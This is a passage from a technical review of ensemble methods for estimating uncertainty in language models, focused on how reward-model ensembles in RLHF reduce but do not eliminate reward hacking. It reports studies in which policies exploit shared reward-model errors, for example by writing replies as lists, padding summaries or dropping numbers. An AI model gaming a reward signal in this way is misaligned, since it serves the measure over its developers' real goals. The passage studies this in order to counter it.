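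A language model that generates text normally keeps its pretrained output layer instead of getting a new random head. LoRA adapters whose B matrix starts at zero also give identical predictions before training. The usual LoRA ensemble therefore lacks random heads, the source of disagreement that worked best in this study. Disagreement can also come from fine-tuning several different pretrained models. On language tasks, agreement between such models also predicted their accuracy, even though they were pretrained on different text.

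### Different data for each adapter

Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, use different data to keep LoRA members apart. They train language models by reinforcement learning to propose molecules, proteins or solutions to mathematical problems, and use disagreement to decide what to try next. All members share one trained body, and each has its own adapter on the output layer:

hᵢ(x) = Wx + BᵢAᵢx

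where x is the list of features that the shared body computes. With 16 members, this took only 7.7% more time and 16.8% more memory than training one model.

Each member gets a random whole-number weight for each response, drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. A weight of 0 excludes the response from that member's training, and a weight of 2 counts it twice. About 37% of the weights are 0, so each member trains on about 63% of the responses, as in bagging. Unlike bagging, this method can assign weights as new responses arrive, before the dataset is complete.

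Bootstrapping trains each member on a different random weighting of the data. Each member therefore has a different loss and a different best solution, which removes one cause of collapse in multi-head networks. These solutions should move closer together as responses accumulate, because epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data, whereas dropout's spread does not.

The LoRA rank limits how members can differ. Two members' raw scores differ by (BᵢAᵢ − BⱼAⱼ)x, which, with rank-8 adapters, can depend on at most 16 directions in the features. A higher rank allows more kinds of disagreement but does not guarantee more disagreement, as the small byte-level models showed. Menet and colleagues also use separate learning rates for the shared body and the adapters so that the members diverge. If the adapters learned too slowly, the shared body could fit most of the data before the members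 diverged.

Differences between the members can be read as disagreement about rewards. If training doubles one response's probability relative to the original model and leaves another's unchanged, the member's implicit reward is β ln 2 higher for the first, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. On molecular design tasks, the variance of these implicit rewards across members correlated almost perfectly with the squared error. The method explores by picking a member at random and using the response it generates, so disagreement between members leads to different solutions. Menet and colleagues report that it needed fewer trials than competing methods to find good solutions.

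The disagreement correlates highly with error, which makes it useful for this search, but the correlation does not show that separately trained models would disagree to the same extent. All members rely on the same features, and their adapters are at the output. Zamparo and colleagues found that resetting layers near the input restored significantly more diversity than resetting layers near the output.

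### Models from different developers

Developers have already pretrained many language models separately. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights each: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The method needs only the models' answers, with no training or access to their probabilities. It also avoids the assumption behind the distilled draft models that noisy copies of one model can stand in for separately trained ones.

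They score how similar two answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1, and calculate

uncertainty within the model = 1 − average similarity among its own answers

disagreement between models = average similarity among its own answers − average similarity to the other models' answers

Suppose a model gives the same wrong date every time, and its answers have an average similarity of 0.4 to those of the other models. Its own uncertainty is 0, so asking it again would give no sign of the error, but its disagreement with the other models is 0.6. Total uncertainty is the sum of the two. To keep the comparison fair, Hamidieh and colleagues used ten answers in both cases, either two from each of the five models or ten from one.

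Across ten tasks, including question answering, translation, summarisation and mathematics, total uncertainty separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own uncertainty did. Disagreement helped most when a model gave consistent answers, and less as the model's own uncertainty rose. Among the 5% of answers where the model's own uncertainty was lowest, disagreement was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

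This is direct evidence for the value of confident contradictions, which Abe and colleagues' comparison of averages could not rule out.

Disagreement was most informative on tasks with one correct answer, such as factual questions and translation. Two good summaries of an article can differ in content, so a difference doesn't necessarily mean either is wrong.

Separately developed models also disagree for a different reason than models that differ only in their seed. They learned from different data and went through different fine-tuning, so one may have learned a fact that was missing from another's training data. A contradiction is a good reason to check the answer, but it does not show that either model's training data left the answer uncertain. The developers probably used much of the same web text, so all five models can also have learned the same mistake and will then agree on it.

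## Reward models that share a network

Developers often train a language model on the scores that a second model, the reward model, gives to its answers. Errors in a reward model do more harm than errors in an ordinary classifier, because training pushes the language model towards answers the reward model overrates. An ensemble of reward models can expose such answers if its members disagree about them. Ensembles whose members share their pretraining expose fewer of these answers, and even separately pretrained members overrate some of the same ones.

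### How optimisation exploits errors

A reward model is usually a language model with a new output head that returns a single number. Given a prompt x and a response y, it returns a reward r(x, y). It learns from pairs of responses that people have compared. Training fits the rewards to the formula

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp[r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)])

so a response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being the preferred one.

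The policy is the language model that writes the responses. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the policy's weights to raise its average reward, usually with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy.

Both methods favour overrated responses as well as good ones. If a reward is the true quality plus an error, the highest of 10,000 rewards probably includes a large positive error. RLHF also causes distribution shift, because the policy moves away from the kind of responses the reward model was trained on. Beyond some point, the reward keeps rising while the true quality falls. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

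### Taking the minimum or penalising variance

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the rewards r₁ to r_M of an ensemble. The first is the average. The second is the minimum, which stays low as long as one member does not overrate the response. The third subtracts a multiple of the members' variance:

R = r̄ − λ · (1/M) Σ (rₘ − r̄)²

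where r̄ is the average reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the invented example below, three members score a good answer, whose true quality is 2, and a flawed answer, whose true quality is 1. In the second row, only the first member overrates the flawed answer, by 4.5 points. In the third row, all three members make the same error.

| Answer | Members' rewards | Average | Minimum | Average − 0.5 × variance |
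|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Flawed, one member overrates it | 5.5, 1.2, 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Flawed, all members overrate it | 5.5, 5.7, 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.49 |

When one member is wrong, the average gives the flawed answer the higher score, but the minimum and the variance penalty rank the good answer first. The flawed answer ranks first under every rule when all three members share the error, because the variance is only 0.03 and the penalty is close to zero.

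Taking the minimum also requires members to score on the same scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that adding a constant to all of a member's rewards for one prompt does not change its training loss, which depends only on differences between rewards. If one member's rewards for a prompt are all ten points lower than the others', the minimum is that member's reward. The paper therefore adds a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

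### What the rewards cannot show

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make the worked example general. Suppose each member's error is c + uₘ, where c is the same for all members and the uₘ are independent of c and of each other. Then

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / M

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/M) · Var(u)

Disagreement depends only on the members' separate errors, which averaging already reduces. The shared error c does not appear in the second formula, and adding members does not shrink it in the first.

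They also prove that no calculation on the rewards alone can detect the shared error. Rewards of 5.5, 5.7 and 5.3 could belong to a flawed answer that every member overrates by 4.5 points, or to an excellent answer that they score correctly. Distinguishing the two requires outside information, such as a person's judgment or a mathematical answer that a program can check.

If the correlation between members' errors is ρ, an ensemble of M members is worth M / [1 + (M − 1)ρ] independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five members are worth 1.7, and adding more can never raise the total above two. In one test, Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were worth about 1.5. This estimate may be too low, because they measured the errors against another learned model, and any mistake by that model looks like an error shared by all four.

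### Full ensembles from one pretrained model

Measuring true quality with people is expensive, so Coste and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had done earlier. The gold model, which had 7 billion weights, labelled the preference data for much smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion weights, and then scored the policy's final answers. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

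Each ensemble had five whole reward models, but all five were fine-tuned copies of one pretrained Pythia model. They were trained on the same data and differed only in the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the training examples.

With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles improved the gold reward over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the models' rewards still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not.

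In RLHF, taking the minimum of the members' rewards or penalising their variance reduced overoptimisation, but prevented it only when combined with a small Kullback–Leibler penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. The ensemble therefore did more than keep the policy close to its starting point. Members with shared pretraining evidently disagreed enough to help, but the experiment did not include a separately pretrained ensemble, so it does not show how much disagreement was lost by sharing pretraining.

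### Separate pretraining against separate fine-tuning

Eisenstein and colleagues made that comparison. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, using a different seed each time for the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks included summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a conversation. The labels came from people rather than a gold model.

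The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary preference data. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. To test whether they still agreed under optimisation, the researchers used one reward model to pick the best of many responses, then scored that response with the others. Lower scores from the others suggest that the first model overrated it.

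The last column below divides the drop in score among models with the same pretraining by the drop among models with different pretraining.

| Task and size of reward model | Drop, same pretraining | Drop, different pretraining | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (best of 64), 220 million weights | 0.077 | 0.283 | 27% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 0.163 | 0.559 | 29% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 0.250 | 0.532 | 47% |
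| Replies (best of 32), 220 million | 0.128 | 0.357 | 36% |
| Replies, 770 million | 0.157 | 0.329 | 48% |
| Replies, 3 billion | 0.196 | 0.330 | 59% |

Fine-tuned copies of one model therefore revealed about a quarter to three-fifths as much overrating as separately pretrained models did. This shortfall is consistent with the effect of late branching in language models. The shortfall was smaller for larger reward models, mostly because their fine-tuned copies disagreed more.

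As RLHF training went on, the reward models' rankings of the policy's responses differed even more, especially when the Kullback–Leibler penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining.

Greater disagreement also went with better results. Eisenstein and colleagues used an even larger reward model to compare the chosen responses with those of the original policy. When the largest reward models being tested chose the best of 64 summaries, the chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five fine-tuned copies and 90.0% with five separately pretrained models. These ensembles averaged their members' scores, which usually worked as well as taking the minimum or penalizing the standard deviation.

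The difference was greatest when small reward models guided RLHF with a weak penalty. The next table gives the larger model's scores for replies when the reward models had 220 million weights and the outputs of five members were averaged.

| Kullback–Leibler penalty | Single reward model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
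| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a penalty of 0.1, which kept optimisation mild, the two ensembles looked the same. With a penalty of 0.025, which allowed stronger optimisation, the ensemble with shared pretraining lost almost all of its score, while the other lost about a fifth.

These scores may still overstate how well the ensembles perform, since the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on those data, showed more reward hacking in the RLHF policies.

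### Errors that separate pretraining did not remove

Some reward hacking remained even when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to give helpful replies, the share of replies written as lists rose to about 50% with the ensemble and with three of its members. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists.

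Under the ensemble, the summaries and the longest passage copied from the original post both doubled in length. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Separate pretraining helped little there, perhaps because very short summaries easily avoid factual errors and every reward model gave them high scores.

The training data partly explains the longer summaries, because people had preferred slightly longer ones. All the reward models could learn to favour length, as all the skin-lesion classifiers could learn to use the surgeons' ink marks, and RLHF then exaggerated it. The lists are harder to explain, since they were no more common among preferred replies than among rejected ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the policy far from the training data, to responses where all the reward models extrapolate in the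 same wrong direction.

### Disagreement that only weakly tracks error

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) had already cast doubt on reward models with shared pretraining. They fine-tuned whole copies of one language model on comparisons between summaries. Each copy had a new random head, and each comparison counted either twice or not at all in a given copy's training.

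They first used disagreement to choose which comparisons people would label. The reward model was no better when they picked 4,096 comparisons on which the members disagreed than when they picked 4,096 at random.

To test how well disagreement tracks error, they trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human labels and used its probabilities to generate new labels. This gave them the true probability for each comparison, so they could measure the ensemble's error. The rank correlation between the members' variance and that error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in error at best. The averaged predictions were still well calibrated.

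Gleave and Irving suspected that shared pretraining had made the ensemble members too similar, but they did not train a separately pretrained ensemble for comparison. The later T5 experiment supports the idea that shared pretraining reduces diversity. It did not repeat their correlation test, so it does not show how closely the disagreement of separately pretrained reward models tracks their error.

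### Linear heads and LoRA members

Five whole reward models take a lot of memory during RLHF, which must also hold the policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared three kinds of ensemble with three members each, all starting from one Llama model with 7 billion weights:

- The full ensemble fine-tuned three whole copies of the model.
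- The linear ensemble trained three heads together with one shared body.
- The LoRA ensemble first trained a shared body and heads in the same way, then gave each member its own adapter and trained the adapters and heads on further data.

With best-of-n sampling, the LoRA ensemble did as well as the full ensemble, and both did better than the linear one. In RLHF, the LoRA ensemble did best, scoring 4.35 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, compared with 4.20 for the linear ensemble. The same table lists 4.16 for the full ensemble, but according to the paper's text, RLHF with a full ensemble took too much memory to run, so it is unclear what that figure measures.

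The adapters could have produced these scores by making each member a better reward model, so the scores do not show that the LoRA members disagreed more than the heads did. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found that subtracting a multiple of the members' standard deviation from their average worked about as well as using the average alone. One would expect this if the members disagreed little, or by similar amounts on every response.

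Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA members gave poor uncertainty estimates and tried to push them apart. They stack the members' A matrices into one tall matrix and reward a large value of

(sum of its singular values) / (square root of the sum of its squared entries)

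The ratio is 1 when two members' A matrices are both the single row (1, 0), and 1.41 when one is (1, 0) and the other is (0, 1). The term therefore encourages members to use different directions in the features.

Without this term, disagreement among five LoRA members rose quickly as the policy began to move away from its starting point, but then barely differed between good responses and those of an overoptimised policy. With the term, disagreement kept rising as optimisation continued. The weight penalty on linear heads had not produced this improvement.

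The loss may have caused part of the original problem, because the version printed in Zhai and colleagues' paper depends on the members' average reward. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues had already found that training image networks on their average removed diversity.

In RLHF, the gold reward eventually fell when the policy trained on the average reward of the diverse LoRA ensemble. Subtracting the members' standard deviation from that average prevented the fall on the summarisation task. The comparison did not include a full ensemble, so it does not show how much of a full ensemble's disagreement the adapters kept.

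### Three heads that matched three models

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) report the most favourable result for shared networks in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*. They put three linear heads on one reward model of 1.3 billion weights, trained the body and heads together, and used the minimum of the three rewards. In RLHF, a single reward model led to overoptimisation, but the three heads reached about the same gold reward as an ensemble of three whole models. The heads needed one epoch of reward training, compared with three for the full ensemble.

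Two ensembles can reach the same gold reward even if their members disagree by different amounts. If the three heads always gave identical rewards, their minimum would equal the reward from any one of them, and the ensemble would be equivalent to a single reward model. It could still do better than the ordinary single model if training through three heads, or for fewer epochs, produced better features. The branches of TreeNets were more accurate than separate networks for a similar reason.

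Two tests could settle this. One is to run RLHF with only one of the three heads. If the gold reward still holds up, disagreement between the heads was not responsible. The other is to compare the spread of the heads' rewards with the spread of the full ensemble's on responses from late in training, when the policy has moved furthest from its starting point. Ahmed and colleagues instead examine calibration, which depends on the combined reward.

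The full ensembles used for comparison were also a weaker standard than they sound. Members shared their pretraining in the ensembles of Coste and colleagues and of Zhang, Chen and colleagues. Ahmed and colleagues describe reward models that start from a fine-tuned language model and mention no separate pretraining. In the T5 experiment, ensembles with shared pretraining revealed at most about three-fifths of the overrating that ensembles with separately pretrained members revealed.

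*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) offers some evidence that reward heads sharing a network do not completely collapse into agreement. Its experiment used several heads on one Gemma model with 2 billion weights, and the heads had only 20,480 trainable weights in total. They gave different rewards to the same responses on questions about chat, safety and reasoning, which the paper interprets as meaningful variation in learned preferences.

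Part of that variation may come from the heads' random starting weights, which would make it less useful. The usual loss hardly constrains a head's weights for features that both responses to a prompt share, so those weights can keep their starting values. Two heads would then give different rewards to every response and still agree on which response is better. Comparing the members' reward differences between two responses to the same prompt, instead of their rewards, would remove this effect.

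### Evaluators from different families

The experiments from 2022 to 2024 used reward models that are small by today's standards, but work from 2026 supports their main finding that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains from optimising a reward model carry over to the true reward when the two are close on average, and derives how fast averaging an ensemble narrows the gap between them. Under Afrin and Shihab's formula, errors shared by all members limit how close the averaged reward can get to the true reward.

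Afrin and Shihab also tested every combination of five evaluators on school mathematics problems, choosing among up to 32 answers from a small language model. Using all five evaluators instead of one raised the share of problems answered correctly by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The rule for combining scores made no clear difference. Choosing by the average score gave a correct answer on 12 of 120 test problems, and choosing by the minimum gave one on 13. The small model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so this is a weak test of the rules.

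Models from different developers should share fewer errors than T5 models that differ only in their seed. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgments of four such models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and used the result as the reward for training on mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

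One of the four evaluators was the model in training, and the reward was the average of the four judgments, which a single badly mistaken model can raise. The experiment therefore does not show whether all four models came to overrate the same wrong answers or only some did, in which case the minimum would have exposed the errors. The four separate judgments on answers from late in training would settle this.
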